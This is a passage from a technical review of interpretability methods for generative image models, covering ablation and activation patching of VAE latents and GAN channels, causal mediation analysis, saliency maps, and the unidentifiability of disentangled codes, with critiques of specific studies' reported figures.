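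The failure was less severe on Shapes3D, where the VQ-VAE's CES was 9.424 and all ten dimensions passed the cutoff of 1, although the paper describes its CES as nearly zero throughout. The sweeps on Shapes3D evidently crossed from one codebook entry to another. Such a crossing can change several factors at once and may depend on the values of the other coordinates.

Roy and colleagues propose swapping one codebook index for another as a better intervention. The decoder would then always receive an entry it was trained on, and choosing replacements in proportion to how often real images use them would keep rare entries from dominating the average. A predictor trained on labelled data could again measure the effects on individual factors in the decoded images. The results would describe codebook entries, and a single entry may represent a combination of shape, size and position.

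## Ablating and patching hidden units inside the network

Ablating each dimension of a ten-dimensional code separately takes only ten ablations, but the layers around the code contain many more units. The encoder in Roy and colleagues' image study has 224 convolutional channels, and a single middle layer of a GAN can have 512. Those 512 channels form 130,816 pairs and about 4 × 10³⁵ sets of 20, so nobody can test every combination.

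Hidden units also have no fixed scale. In a VAE, the KL term roughly fixes the scale of each latent dimension, so a sweep from −3 to 3 makes sense. For a hidden unit followed by a ReLU, multiplying the incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing the outgoing weights by ten makes its activations ten times larger without changing the output. Replacement values therefore have to be zero, which has the same weaknesses here as it does for latent dimensions, or come from the unit's own activations.

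Later layers may compensate for a missing unit with information from other units, or suppress a value that does not fit the rest of the image. Researchers who intervene on a hidden unit therefore have to measure the effect in the final output, and this effect can differ from one image to the next.

### Matching channels to objects

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, developed the first systematic method for interpreting and testing the hidden units of a GAN. They studied Progressive GANs, which build an image through a series of convolutional layers, trained on photographs of scenes such as churches, bedrooms and kitchens. Each unit was a channel, which produces a grid of activations with one value per location. The matching procedure is:

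1. Generate an image and record the channel's grid of activations.
2. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and mark the locations where the activation exceeds a threshold.
3. Use a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, to mark where each class of object appears.
4. Over many images, divide the number of pixels marked in both steps by the number marked in at least one. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU).

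The channel's label is the class with the highest IoU. In a dining-room generator, one channel matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, even though the tables varied in colour, material and viewpoint. If the two marked regions are the same size, about half of each lies inside the other at this IoU. The cutoff for a match was much lower, at 0.05 (together with a pixel accuracy above 0.75), which allows an overlap of less than 10 per cent.

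A channel can have a high IoU without being monosemantic. Suppose a channel activates exactly on sofas and windows, which cover equal areas. Its IoU is 0.5 for each class, higher than the table channel's, but the method labels it with only one of them. Listing each channel's second-best match would reveal many such cases.

Bau and colleagues also asked crowd workers to describe each of the 512 channels in one layer of a living-room generator in one or two words. The workers saw the images that activated the channel most strongly, with the active regions highlighted. For 201 channels, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The automatic method gave 154 of these channels a confident label, and 104 of those labels matched the workers' word. Most of the other labels differed only slightly, such as "curtain" for "window".

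Other raters judged five of the 154 automatic labels to be wrong. In one case, people called a channel "sofa" after seeing its top 20 images, but across 1,000 images it overlapped more with ceilings. The channel may well be polysemantic, and anyone who looked only at its strongest activations would miss this.

The matches also varied by layer. The first convolutional layer had almost none, while layers 4 to 7 had many channels that matched objects and their parts. From layer 10 onwards, channels mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

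### Removing and inserting objects

A channel can match an object without helping to draw it, so Bau and colleagues also intervened on sets of channels. They ablated a set by changing its activations to zero, and inserted it by giving each channel its average activation at places where the object appears. For a set U and an object class c, the average causal effect is

δ(U → c) = E[s(c) after insertion] − E[s(c) after ablation]

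where s(c) is 1 at locations where the segmentation network finds the object and 0 elsewhere. Dividing by the object's usual frequency makes rare and common objects comparable.

Objects tended to depend on more than one channel. To find a suitable set of channels, the researchers gave every channel an intervention strength between 0 and 1 and adjusted the strengths to maximise δ, with a penalty that favoured small sets. They then kept the 20 channels with the highest strengths.

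In a conference-room generator, ablating 20 of the 512 channels in a layer removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which channels were ablated. Tables and chairs became smaller but rarely disappeared. Bau and colleagues suggest that objects are hard to remove when they nearly always appear in that type of scene, as chairs do in conference rooms. Redundant channels could produce the same result. In the living-room generator, 65 channels matched sofas, so removing 20 of them would leave 45. Ablating larger sets of chair channels would help distinguish the two explanations.

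*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, a follow-up by Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), gives a clearer measurement of what remains. They took a church generator and removed the 20 channels that best matched trees. Over 10,000 images, tree pixels fell by 53.3 per cent, so nearly half remained. Where trees disappeared, the generator drew the walls and windows behind them.

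The follow-up also found redundancy in a kitchen generator. One channel's peak activation predicted with 78.2 per cent accuracy whether an image contained a large window, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But the generator often drew large windows while this channel was inactive, which suggests other channels can draw them too.

The effect of inserting units depends heavily on context. Activating the same 20 door channels produced doors on buildings, in a size and style that suited each building, but almost never in trees or the sky. When Bau and colleagues traced these interventions through the network in the first study, the change grew until layer 12 and was larger on buildings than near trees or sky. A researcher who activated the channels only in the sky would wrongly conclude that they have no function.

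The researchers looked at each channel's ten most strongly activating images and picked 20 channels that produced obvious visual defects, which took about ten minutes. They measured the effect of ablating channels with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of generated and real images are more alike. Ablating the 20 channels reduced FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random channels left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired images to the originals 72.4 per cent of the time, against 49.9 per cent for the random ablation. The researchers calculated FID on 10,000 images chosen because they strongly activated the defective channels, so the improvement for ordinary images is probably smaller.

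These experiments show that small sets of channels have fairly specific effects. They do not show that individual channels are monosemantic, because the search selects sets for their effect on the target object and does not penalise effects on other objects. A better test would ablate each channel separately and measure the change in every object class. The effective number of factors could then summarise each channel's effects, as it does for a latent dimension.

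### Single channels that control one attribute

In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) found many attributes in StyleGAN2 that can each be controlled by a single channel. StyleGAN2 first maps a random vector z to an intermediate code w of 512 numbers. Each layer then turns w into one style parameter per channel, which scales that channel's contribution across the whole image. A generator that produces 1024 by 1024 pixel faces has 6,048 style parameters for its feature channels and 3,040 for converting features to colour.

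Wu and colleagues found that the style parameters were more disentangled than either latent code. They used classifiers to label generated faces with 31 attributes, such as smiling and grey hair, and calculated DCI disentanglement scores of 0.31 for z, 0.54 for w and 0.75 for the style parameters. The last score mainly reflects the channels that help to predict these attributes, so it is weak evidence about the other channels.

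To find channels with local effects, the researchers calculated how strongly each pixel would respond to a small change in each style parameter. They compared the most responsive pixels with regions such as hair, mouth and clothes in 1,000 images. They counted a channel as locally active if one region was the best match in most of the images and no other region was the best match more than half as often.

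This rule favours monosemantic channels. A channel that mainly affects hair in 60 per cent of images and the mouth in 35 per cent fails, because 35 is more than half of 60. Wu and colleagues report with some surprise that each selected channel appears to control a single attribute, but the rule had already removed many of the channels most likely to control several. A local channel can still be polysemantic, for example if it changes both the colour and length of hair.

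The selected channels often had no clear meaning either. Among the five most localised channels for each of nine facial and other regions, the researchers judged 37 of 45 meaningful. Among the top 20 for each region, they judged 103 of 180 meaningful, or 57 per cent.

In a second search, Wu and colleagues started from 26 attributes and looked for channels that controlled them. For each attribute, they took 1,000 faces that strongly showed it and calculated how far each style channel's value differed from its average over all generated faces. They ranked the channels by how large and consistent this difference was and checked the top 30 by eye. For 16 of the 26 attributes, they found at least one channel that controlled the attribute on its own, and for 14 of these the top-ranked channel did so.

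The 16 successes involve 33 different channels, about half a per cent of the 6,048. They include a channel for earrings that the paper marks as entangled with gender. Another channel appears under both "black hair" and "blond hair". It counts as polysemantic only if these are separate factors rather than two values of one factor, hair colour.

The ten failures included "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". Several of these attributes correlate with others in the training photographs, and "young" combines wrinkles, grey hair and glasses, each of which had its own channel. The search also missed single-channel controls for arched and bushy eyebrows, which the search for local effects had found.

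To measure side effects, Wu and colleagues moved a face a fixed amount towards a target attribute and recorded how much the classifiers' scores for other attributes changed. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, changing a single channel had smaller side effects than two earlier methods that change many channels together. The classifiers are imperfect, and the one for lipstick gave different results for men and women wearing it. The researchers therefore also measured how much the scores changed when only fine details of the hair, skin and background varied, to give a noise level for the comparison.

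### The channels without a match

Neither study reports what proportion of all channels are monosemantic. The table shows how many channels passed each study's test.

| Generator | Test | Channels that passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN, living rooms, one layer | Consistent human description | 201 of 512 | 39% |
| StyleGAN2, faces | Local effect on one region | 1,871 of 6,048 | 31% |
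| StyleGAN2, cars | Local effect on one region | 913 of 5,952 | 15% |
| StyleGAN2, bedrooms | Local effect on one region | 421 of 5,376 | 8% |

The true share of monosemantic channels could be higher or lower than these shares. A channel with a match can also encode a second factor that nobody noticed, like the imagined channel for sofas and windows, while one without a match can encode a single factor that the test cannot recognise. In the living-room generator, for instance, one channel responded to the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed images, for which the segmentation network had no label. A StyleGAN2 channel that controlled only lighting would fail the test for local effects because it would change the whole image.

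The remaining channels may be polysemantic, have almost no effect, or contribute to factors that are spread over many channels. Ablating them one by one would identify those with almost no effect. Separating the other two cases would require measuring effects on many factors and comparing single with joint ablations.

### Neurons in diffusion models

Recent work on diffusion models has mostly looked for neurons in order to delete a concept, such as an artist's style, from a text-to-image model. The most direct test of individual neurons is in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026), which identified neurons associated with particular concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and set their activations to zero.

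Zeroing 23 "Van Gogh" neurons removed the painter's style but also changed images of unrelated concepts, which suggests that at least some of the neurons are polysemantic. Zeroing all 14 "dog" neurons did not stop the model from drawing dogs, which suggests that information about dogs is spread beyond those neurons.

The evidence is example images, so it does not show how often either effect occurs. Zeroing 23 neurons could also disturb unrelated images just by producing unusual activations. Ablating 23 random neurons, as Bau and colleagues did with channels, would show how much of the damage is specific to the Van Gogh neurons.

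*Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) also argues that deleting neurons damages unrelated content because the neurons are polysemantic, and uses sparse autoencoder features instead. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured overlap in larger components by comparing which linear modules of Stable Diffusion 1.4 responded to 40 concepts. For some pairs of concepts, up to 71 per cent of the modules that responded to either concept responded to both. But each module is a whole layer of weights, so two concepts could use the same module without sharing a neuron. The method also compares each concept with an empty prompt, so it may select modules that respond to almost any prompt.

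Ablation may also be the wrong intervention if a concept depends on the relationship between neurons. In an experiment with the concept "cat", *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) changed the weights through which a text prompt influences the image. Halving all of these weights barely changed the cats. A slight rotation of a whole layer's weights clearly changed the concept, while rotating each neuron's weights separately badly damaged the images. This is a small demonstration with one concept, but it is consistent with concepts being encoded as directions across many neurons.

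Diffusion models use the same neurons at every denoising step, so a neuron could affect an image's layout in early steps and its texture in late ones. Ablating the neuron at every step would show both effects at once, so repeating the ablation over separate ranges of steps would be more informative.

### Activation patching and mediation in a VAE encoder

Activation patching is well suited to a VAE encoder when the factors of variation are known. If two images, x and x̃, differ only in shape, we can run x through the encoder while replacing one hidden unit's activation with its activation for x̃. Any resulting change in μ, the vector of latent means, shows what information about shape that unit passes on.

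A small encoder shows how to interpret the result. Let s be shape and t be size, each either 0 or 1, and let the hidden units and latent means be

h₁ = s + t  h₂ = s − t + 1

μ₁ = ½ (h₁ + h₂ − 1)  μ₂ = ½ (h₁ − h₂ + 1)

The latent dimensions are monosemantic, since μ₁ equals the shape s and μ₂ equals the size t, but each hidden unit depends on both. Changing the shape from 0 to 1 moves μ from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Patching only h₁ moves it to (0.5, 0.5), which includes a false change in size. Patching only h₂ moves it to (0.5, −0.5). Patching both units cancels the false changes. A code can therefore be perfectly disentangled even if every hidden unit used to compute it is polysemantic.

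Causal mediation analysis asks what share of a factor's effect passes through a component. In their follow-up on tabular data, Roy and colleagues calculate it as

mediated share = (TE − RE) / TE

where TE, the total effect, is the distance that μ moves when the input changes. RE is the remaining effect, the distance that μ still moves when the component keeps its original activations. In the small encoder, changing the shape gives TE = 1. Keeping h₁ fixed leaves μ at (0.5, −0.5), so RE ≈ 0.71 and the mediated share of h₁ is 0.29. The share of h₂ is also 0.29. The two shares add up to only 0.59, although all of the information passes through these two units, because distances in different directions do not add up like ordinary numbers.

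The image study defines mediation differently. It gives the component its new activations while everything else keeps its original ones, and divides the resulting effect by TE. The two definitions can disagree completely. Suppose two hidden units both rise from 0 to 1 when the shape changes:

| How the latent mean combines the units | Share when only unit 1 changes | Share when only unit 1 stays fixed |
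|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Larger value | 1 | 0 |
| Smaller value | 0 | 1 |

With the larger value, either unit alone can produce the full effect, so changing only unit 1 gives a share of 1 and holding it fixed gives 0. With the smaller value, the effect requires both units and these results are reversed. Reporting both shares therefore reveals redundancy that a reader could miss from either one alone.

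### Patching a whole layer

Patching a whole layer of a purely sequential encoder gives the same result for every layer, because each layer receives information only from the one before it. If every activation in one layer is replaced with its value for x̃, all later layers compute what they would for x̃, and μ changes by the total effect. If the layer instead keeps its original activations while the input changes to x̃, the change cannot affect later layers. RE is then zero and the mediated share is 1, whatever the layer computes.

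The follow-up found this pattern in its fully connected encoders. Mediated shares were close to 1 for every layer, group of features, architecture and dataset, which Roy and colleagues correctly attribute to the sequential structure. They also take the absence of shares outside the range from 0 to 1 as evidence that the encoder behaves almost linearly. But a sequential encoder gives a share of 1 however nonlinear it is, so this absence provides no evidence about linearity.

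The follow-up tries to isolate each layer's direct contribution by taking that layer's patching effect and subtracting the next layer's. In a sequential encoder, all layers have the same patching effect, so every difference is zero except the last layer's, which equals the entire effect. The paper proves that these contributions add up to the total, but they would be the same for any encoder with this structure.

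Patching individual channels or groups of channels within a layer avoids the problem because the rest of the layer still carries its own information. Whole-layer patching can also be useful in networks with skip connections, which let information bypass a layer.

### Conflicting results for the same VAE study

Roy and colleagues reach opposite conclusions about the β-VAE's encoder in the two versions of their image study. The third convolutional layer mediates 0.613 of the effect of shape in the first version but about 0.001 in the enlarged version, where the first and second layers mediate 0.139 and 0.120. In the enlarged version, they conclude that early layers encode most of the information about the factors and the third only refines it.

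The encoder has three convolutional layers followed by a linear one, with no skip connections, so the correct mediated share is 1 for each convolutional layer. Neither set of numbers can therefore be the mediated share of a whole layer. A convolution does not let information bypass the next layer, although the follow-up suggests that spatial structure makes convolutional encoders partly non-sequential. All the information about shape in μ must pass through the third layer, even in the model where that layer's reported share is 0.001.

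The analyses may have patched only some channels, and perhaps different ones in the two versions. That could produce shares below 1, but those shares would not support conclusions about layers. The enlarged version also contains a table in which mediation strength, supposedly a share of an effect, ranges from about 192 to 588, so the term must also refer to at least one other calculation or scale.

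Circuit modularity is just as inconsistent, since its early-layer scores fell from exactly 1.000 to near zero between the two versions. It equals 1 minus the average correlation between the activation changes that different factors cause in a layer. A score of 1 would mean that the factors use unrelated sets of units, and a score near zero would mean that they all change the same units in similar proportions.

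Even perfectly separate circuits would not normally score 1.000. Suppose each factor changes its own tenth of the units by the same amount. The correlation between two factors is then −0.11, so modularity is 0.89 if the calculation uses absolute correlations and 1.11 if it does not. The score would round to 1.000 only if each factor affected fewer than about one unit in 2,000. Missing or constant activations are a more likely cause of a 1.000 score, since their correlation is undefined and a program may replace it with zero.

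The low scores are doubtful too. On dSprites, the enlarged version reports a modularity of 0.001 for the β-VAE's latent layer. For a score that low, every factor would have to change the ten latent means in almost identical proportions. This is very hard to reconcile with the same model's DCI disentanglement of 0.305, the highest of the six architectures.

These contradictions make the layer-level results from both versions unreliable, including the claim that factors become specialised only at the latent layer. More random seeds would not fix an error in the calculation. Running the code on the four-equation encoder above would be a better first step, because its mediated shares are known exactly. On the real encoder, patching an activation with its own value should have no effect, and patching a complete layer should reproduce the total effect.

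## Attributing latent units to parts of the input and output

Ablation and patching measure what a unit does, but they do not locate the parts of an image that determine its value. Attribution does this by scoring individual pixels. For a latent dimension, it can work backwards through the encoder to score how much each input pixel contributes to the dimension's value, or forwards through the decoder to score how much that value changes each output pixel. The scores form a heat map, often called a saliency map. Two units can have overlapping maps without sharing a factor, even in a very simple encoder.

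### Encoder and decoder maps

The simplest encoder map for latent dimension j is the derivative of its mean μ(j) with respect to each pixel. One backward pass through the encoder gives this derivative for all 4,096 pixels of a dSprites image. Because a derivative describes only very small changes, researchers often use integrated gradients instead. This method compares the image x with a baseline image b, such as a black one, and gives pixel i the score

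(x(i) − b(i)) × the average of ∂μ(j)/∂x(i) along the straight line from b to x

The scores add up to the difference between μ(j) for the image and for the baseline. Shapley values also have this property. They are calculated by switching the pixels from their baseline values to their image values in every possible order and averaging the change that each pixel causes. With thousands of pixels there are too many orders to try, so Gradient SHAP approximates the result by averaging derivatives at random, slightly noisy points between the baseline and the image.

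For the output, the derivative of each pixel with respect to z(j) works like a very short sweep, so it can miss a large effect if the decoder has sharp steps. In the earlier two-class decoder, the derivative at a code of 0.98 is nearly zero, although moving the dimension to −0.98 replaces one class with the other. Averaging the derivative along the path between the two codes recovers the full effect.

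### A three-pixel example

Imagine a row of three pixels that shows a white bar on a black background. The bar always covers the middle pixel. It also covers a fraction L of the left pixel and R of the right pixel, and these fractions are the two pixels' brightnesses. The bar's width is 1 + L + R, and its centre lies (R − L)/2 to the right of the middle. Let the encoder be

μ₁ = L + R  μ₂ = R − L

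so that μ₁ encodes only size and μ₂ only position. The table gives the maps for a bar with L = 0 and R = 0.8, listing the left, middle and right pixels in order.

| Map | Size dimension | Position dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0, 0, 0.8 | 0, 0, 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients, white baseline | −1, 0, −0.2 | 1, 0, −0.2 |

Two latent dimensions that encode different factors can have identical pixel maps. The derivatives differ only in sign, so a heat map that shows magnitudes is the same for both dimensions. With a black baseline, even the signed maps from integrated gradients are identical for this image. The left pixel scores zero because it matches the baseline, although its darkness shows that the bar does not extend to the left. A white baseline gives that pixel most of the weight. Shapley values would not help, because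 for a linear encoder they equal integrated gradients with the same baseline.

If the code instead consists of L and R themselves, their maps do not overlap, but each dimension depends equally on size and position. This is the size and position code rotated by 45 degrees and rescaled. The maps are therefore identical for the monosemantic code and completely separate for the polysemantic one.

Separate maps can also belong to a single factor. If every bar is two pixels wide, then L + R = 1, so R equals 1 − L and either end gives the bar's position. If an encoder computed the position from R alone, its map would cover only the right pixel. The decoder's map would cover both ends, because the decoder has to change both to move the bar.

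### The saliency maps of disentangled VAEs

In *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) tested whether saliency maps identify the factor behind each latent unit. They trained two types of VAE designed for disentanglement, the β-VAE and the TC-VAE, with β set to 1, 5 or 10. The models had three latent dimensions for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and six for dSprites. Training 20 models for each combination of VAE type and β gave 120 models per dataset.

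They used Gradient SHAP with a black baseline to map how much each input pixel contributes to each latent mean. They then calculated the Pearson correlation, across test images and pixels, between the maps of each pair of units in a model, and averaged it over all pairs. A higher β is supposed to strengthen disentanglement, so if units that encode separate factors relied on separate pixels, the correlation should fall as β rises.

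As β increased, the correlation between the units' maps barely fell on MNIST (Spearman rank correlation with β of −0.15) and rose on dSprites (0.43). Individual maps were also hard to interpret, even in the model with the lowest correlation on each dataset. One MNIST unit was sensitive to one image but not to a similar one. A dSprites unit focused on the interior of a square in one image and only on the edges of a square in another. Several units often focused on the same part of an image.

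Crabbé and van der Schaar explain that different factors can involve the same pixels. Both the position and the scale of a shape can be read from its edges, as in the three-pixel example. The degree of overlap between two units' maps therefore does not prove whether they encode the same factor or separate ones. Attribution can still correctly identify which pixels matter. In a separate test on three other encoders, masking the pixels with the highest scores moved the code much further than masking random pixels.

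However, the experiment uses β as a proxy for disentanglement and does not measure how well each model separated its factors. dSprites has labels, so the experiment could have directly compared map correlation with a score such as DCI disentanglement.

Langezaal, Belleman and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *[Re] Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, with five models per setting. Their average map correlations were:

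| β | MNIST, β-VAE | MNIST, TC-VAE | dSprites, β-VAE | dSprites, TC-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.304 | 0.267 |
| 5 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.238 | 0.283 |
| 10 | 0.029 | 0.019 | 0.370 | 0.403 |

These figures support the claim that a higher β does not reliably separate the maps, but the distributions looked quite different from the original ones, and the lowest correlations came from different settings. Crabbé and van der Schaar told the replicators that VAEs vary greatly between runs. Langezaal and colleagues also found that the released code trained five models per setting, not 20. If the original results came from 30 models per dataset, the rise on dSprites would still be unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.02), while the fall on MNIST is compatible with chance with either number of models. Another replication, *Reproducibility Study of "Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised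 Models"*, also reports that the result on β is reproducible.

The near-zero correlations on MNIST do not show that the units rely on different pixels, because the published formula uses signed scores and the sign of a latent dimension is arbitrary. The encoder and decoder can both reverse it without changing the loss. If three units had maps that were identical apart from random signs, their average correlation would be 1 a quarter of the time and −1/3 otherwise, for an expected value of zero.

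Using magnitudes would remove this problem but worsen another. With a black baseline, every unit's map is zero on the black background, and these shared zeros alone can make the maps correlate. If a shape covers 5 per cent of the image, and inside it two units have unrelated scores whose mean equals their standard deviation, the maps still have a correlation of 0.49 over the whole image. A better comparison would use magnitudes and include only the shape's pixels.

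### Training units to have separate maps

Before these results, Liu, Li and colleagues (2019) had tried to improve disentanglement in *Towards Visually Explaining Variational Autoencoders* by training the maps of different latent dimensions to overlap less. Their maps are coarser. Each map is a weighted sum of the channels in the encoder's last convolutional layer, with negative values in the sum set to zero. A channel's weight is the average derivative of the latent dimension with respect to that channel. *Attri-VAE* (2022) computes maps the same way on medical images, for latent dimensions that training has tied to labelled attributes.

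Liu and colleagues added a penalty to FactorVAE for overlap between two dimensions' maps. On dSprites, the best score on the FactorVAE metric rose from about 0.82 to 0.90, with a similar reconstruction error. This is modest evidence of disentanglement, because it compares only the best results and the metric can give a perfect score even when every dimension mixes several factors.

Two dimensions that encode the same factor in opposite directions can also avoid the penalty. Reversing a dimension's sign reverses the sign of the weighted sum, so the regions that the method previously set to zero become the map, and the old map disappears. The two dimensions' maps can therefore have no overlap, although FactorVAE's own loss discourages such copies. In the three-pixel example, a penalty on overlapping pixel maps would favour the polysemantic code over the monosemantic one.

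In *[Re] Reproducibility Study of "Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models"*, Pariza, Pal and colleagues (2023) confirmed the original finding, then trained VAEs on MNIST with an extra penalty on differences between the scores of neighbouring pixels, which encourages smooth maps. With this penalty, the correlation between units' maps clearly fell as β rose. Pariza and colleagues conclude that the maps identify each unit's role better. But the penalty acts on the maps themselves, and the experiment did not test which factors the units encoded, so it shows only that training can produce more distinct maps.

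### Attributing a direction instead of a unit

If a factor lies along a direction that involves several latent dimensions, a map for that direction is more useful than a map for any one of them. Brocki and Chung (2019) introduced such maps in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*. The procedure is:

1. Encode images with and without an attribute, such as a smile.
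2. Subtract the average code of the images without it from the average code of those with it. The result is the concept vector.
3. Take the dot product of the concept vector with the code of a new image. This is the concept score.
4. Calculate the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel of the new image.

With ordinary derivatives, the map is a weighted sum of the maps of the individual dimensions, so it suits a rotated code. In the earlier code that mixed horizontal position x and vertical position y, comparing shapes on the right with shapes on the left gives a concept vector proportional to (0.71, −0.71), so the concept score is proportional to x and does not depend on y.

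Superposition causes interference. In the earlier code for a heart, a square and an ellipse, the concept vector for the heart is (1.5, 0) if each shape appears alone equally often. A square then has a score of −0.75, so its pixels get negative attributions on a map for hearts. Merging can make the method fail completely. In the earlier merged code for shape and size, the average code is zero for both large and small shapes, so the concept vector for size is zero.

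Brocki and Chung applied the method to a VAE with 400 latent dimensions trained on CelebA, using 2,000 images for each attribute. The maps highlighted hats and eyebrows clearly. For smiles, one way of calculating the gradients highlighted the mouth and chin, and another highlighted the teeth and cheeks. The examples were the images with the highest concept scores, so typical results may be less clear. Correlated attributes such as heavy makeup and lipstick remained entangled.

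Dark features often failed to appear on the map. To find out why, Brocki and Chung inserted black or blue squares into photographs. The concept score distinguished images with and without a square for both colours, but the map missed the black square except for parts of its edges. The code therefore contained the information, and the gradient calculation lost it, probably because both of their gradient rules multiply activations by gradients and keep only the positive products. If the rules also apply to the input pixels, a pixel with a value of zero can never appear on the map, just as it cannot with a black baseline.

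Recent studies also favour directions over single units. *Discovering and decoding latent mean-field structure with variational autoencoders* (2026) studied a VAE trained on a physical model that stores several patterns in two-valued variables. The decoder's derivatives gave the patterns only in an unknown mixture, so the researchers separated them with independent component analysis, a method for unmixing independent signals. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) approximated image encoders with a matrix whose main directions matched opponent colour channels, the contrasts between pairs of colours that also occur in human vision.

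*Learning Minimal Representations of Fermionic Ground States* (2025) averaged an encoder's derivatives over 10,000 inputs from quantum physics. The individual averages were of limited use because the input features were correlated, so the researchers combined them into a total sensitivity for each feature. Rotating the latent axes does not change this total, so it can show how much the whole code depends on a feature, but not whether any unit is polysemantic.

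### When attribution adds to ablation

Ablating a latent dimension shows what the decoder uses it for, but not what the encoder bases it on. If ablation links a dimension to hats, an attribution map for the encoder might show that its value also depends on the background. Changing the background while keeping the hat would test this directly. Attribution can also help choose hidden units for ablation with little compute, since one backward pass estimates how a small change in each unit would affect a chosen output. Wu and colleagues used gradients this way to find StyleGAN2 channels with local effects.

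Decoder derivatives can also show other explanations in pixel space. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) studied a classifier that works on a VAE's codes. The paper used the decoder's derivatives to carry importance scores from the latent dimensions to pixels, in order to compare the classifier's evidence with the image regions that people consider important. Using the decoder avoided encoder gradients, which might have dominated the map.

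An attribution map describes one image and can reflect the network's architecture instead of the data. *FADEx* (2026), a method for explaining low-dimensional representations, calculates attributions for each data point separately because different features can matter in different regions of the data. In a weather model, *Tracing the Unlabeled Storm* (2026) found that pixel importance increased with distance from the centre of each patch. The researchers suspected an edge effect of the convolutional layers and did not interpret the pattern as a property of storms. Repeating the calculation on an untrained network with the same architecture is a useful check for such patterns.

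Attribution comes closest to measuring polysemanticity on tabular data, where a column such as age may be a factor. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) varies one latent dimension at a time and records how strongly each output feature responds. If every column is a separate factor, each row of the resulting table shows how many factors a dimension affects. For images, the table lists pixels instead of factors, so counting factors requires the same kind of trained predictor as ablation does.

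## Training a model so that each latent dimension carries one factor

Ablation and attribution can reveal that a latent dimension mixes two factors, but they do not separate the factors. An alternative is to train the model to keep the factors separate from the start. This is difficult because a code that mixes the factors can explain the data as well as one that separates them.

### Why the images alone cannot fix the axes

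Suppose a VAE's codes follow the standard normal prior, with horizontal position in dimension 1 and vertical position in dimension 2. If we rotate every code by 45 degrees and add a first step to the decoder that rotates it back, the rotated codes still follow the prior, because a standard normal distribution looks the same in every direction. The decoder also draws the same images equally often. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, state formally that with such a prior, neither the likelihood of the data nor the lower bound on it that VAEs maximise depends on the rotation, as long as the encoder's noise can rotate too.

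An asymmetric prior does not solve the problem. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a more general theorem. If z has two or more independent coordinates with a probability density, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but almost everywhere each coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z.

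One such function acts on two independent factors, each uniform between 0 and 1. It converts each factor to the standard normal value at the same percentile, rotates the pair clockwise by 45 degrees, and converts the results back to percentiles. The two outputs are also independent and uniform, but changing only the first factor changes both of them. For example, moving the factors from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.5) moves the outputs from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.82, 0.18).

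A decoder that first inverts f produces the same images from the mixed code. Someone who sees only the images therefore cannot tell which code generated them, and any method that recovers one of the two codes fails to recover the other. Locatello and colleagues conclude that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. The theorem covers arbitrary generative models, so real data may still have structure that a suitable model can exploit.

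### Why VAEs often align anyway

Ordinary VAEs do contain such an assumption, apparently by accident. The encoder gives each latent dimension its own σ, so the noise in different dimensions is independent, and the posterior cannot stretch along a diagonal. Rolínek and colleagues show the consequence with a small linear decoder that turns x and y into three pixel values:

4x + y  −3x + y  5x − y

Noise in the code causes an average squared error of 50σ(x)² + 3σ(y)², where 50 and 3 are the sums of the squared coefficients of x and y. When the noise is small, precision adds −ln(σ(x)σ(y)) to the KL term, so this contribution stays constant if the product σ(x)σ(y) is fixed at p. The smallest error for a given p is 2√150 p ≈ 24.5p, which the encoder reaches by making x much more precise than y. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, the two sums become 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest error rises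 to 52.4p. To return to the original error, the encoder must reduce p by a factor of 2.14, which adds about 0.76 nats to the KL term for every image.

The decoder tolerates much more noise in y than in x, but a VAE can use this difference only when x and y lie along different axes. A posterior with correlated noise could use it at any rotation. The general theorem of Rolínek and colleagues treats the decoder as linear around each code and holds the average reconstruction fixed. Under these conditions, small movements along different latent dimensions of the best code change the image in perpendicular directions. This is close to principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data by perpendicular directions in order of variance.

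One test of the explanation used a β-VAE whose encoder could produce correlated noise. On dSprites, it scored 0.12 on a variant of the disentanglement metric MIG, compared with 0.33 for the usual β-VAE and 0.09 for an autoencoder without noise. This is good evidence that the independent noise causes the alignment.

However, the VAE aligns its latent dimensions with directions of variance, which may not match the factors. In the three-pixel example, x and y are not quite the best axes because their effects on the pixels are not perpendicular. Turning the axes by about 5 degrees lowers the error from 24.5p to 23.2p, so the best code mixes the factors slightly in both dimensions. If two factors have equally strong, perpendicular effects, all rotations are equally good under the linear argument, so it does not fully explain why Higgins and colleagues so often found horizontal and vertical position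 on separate axes.

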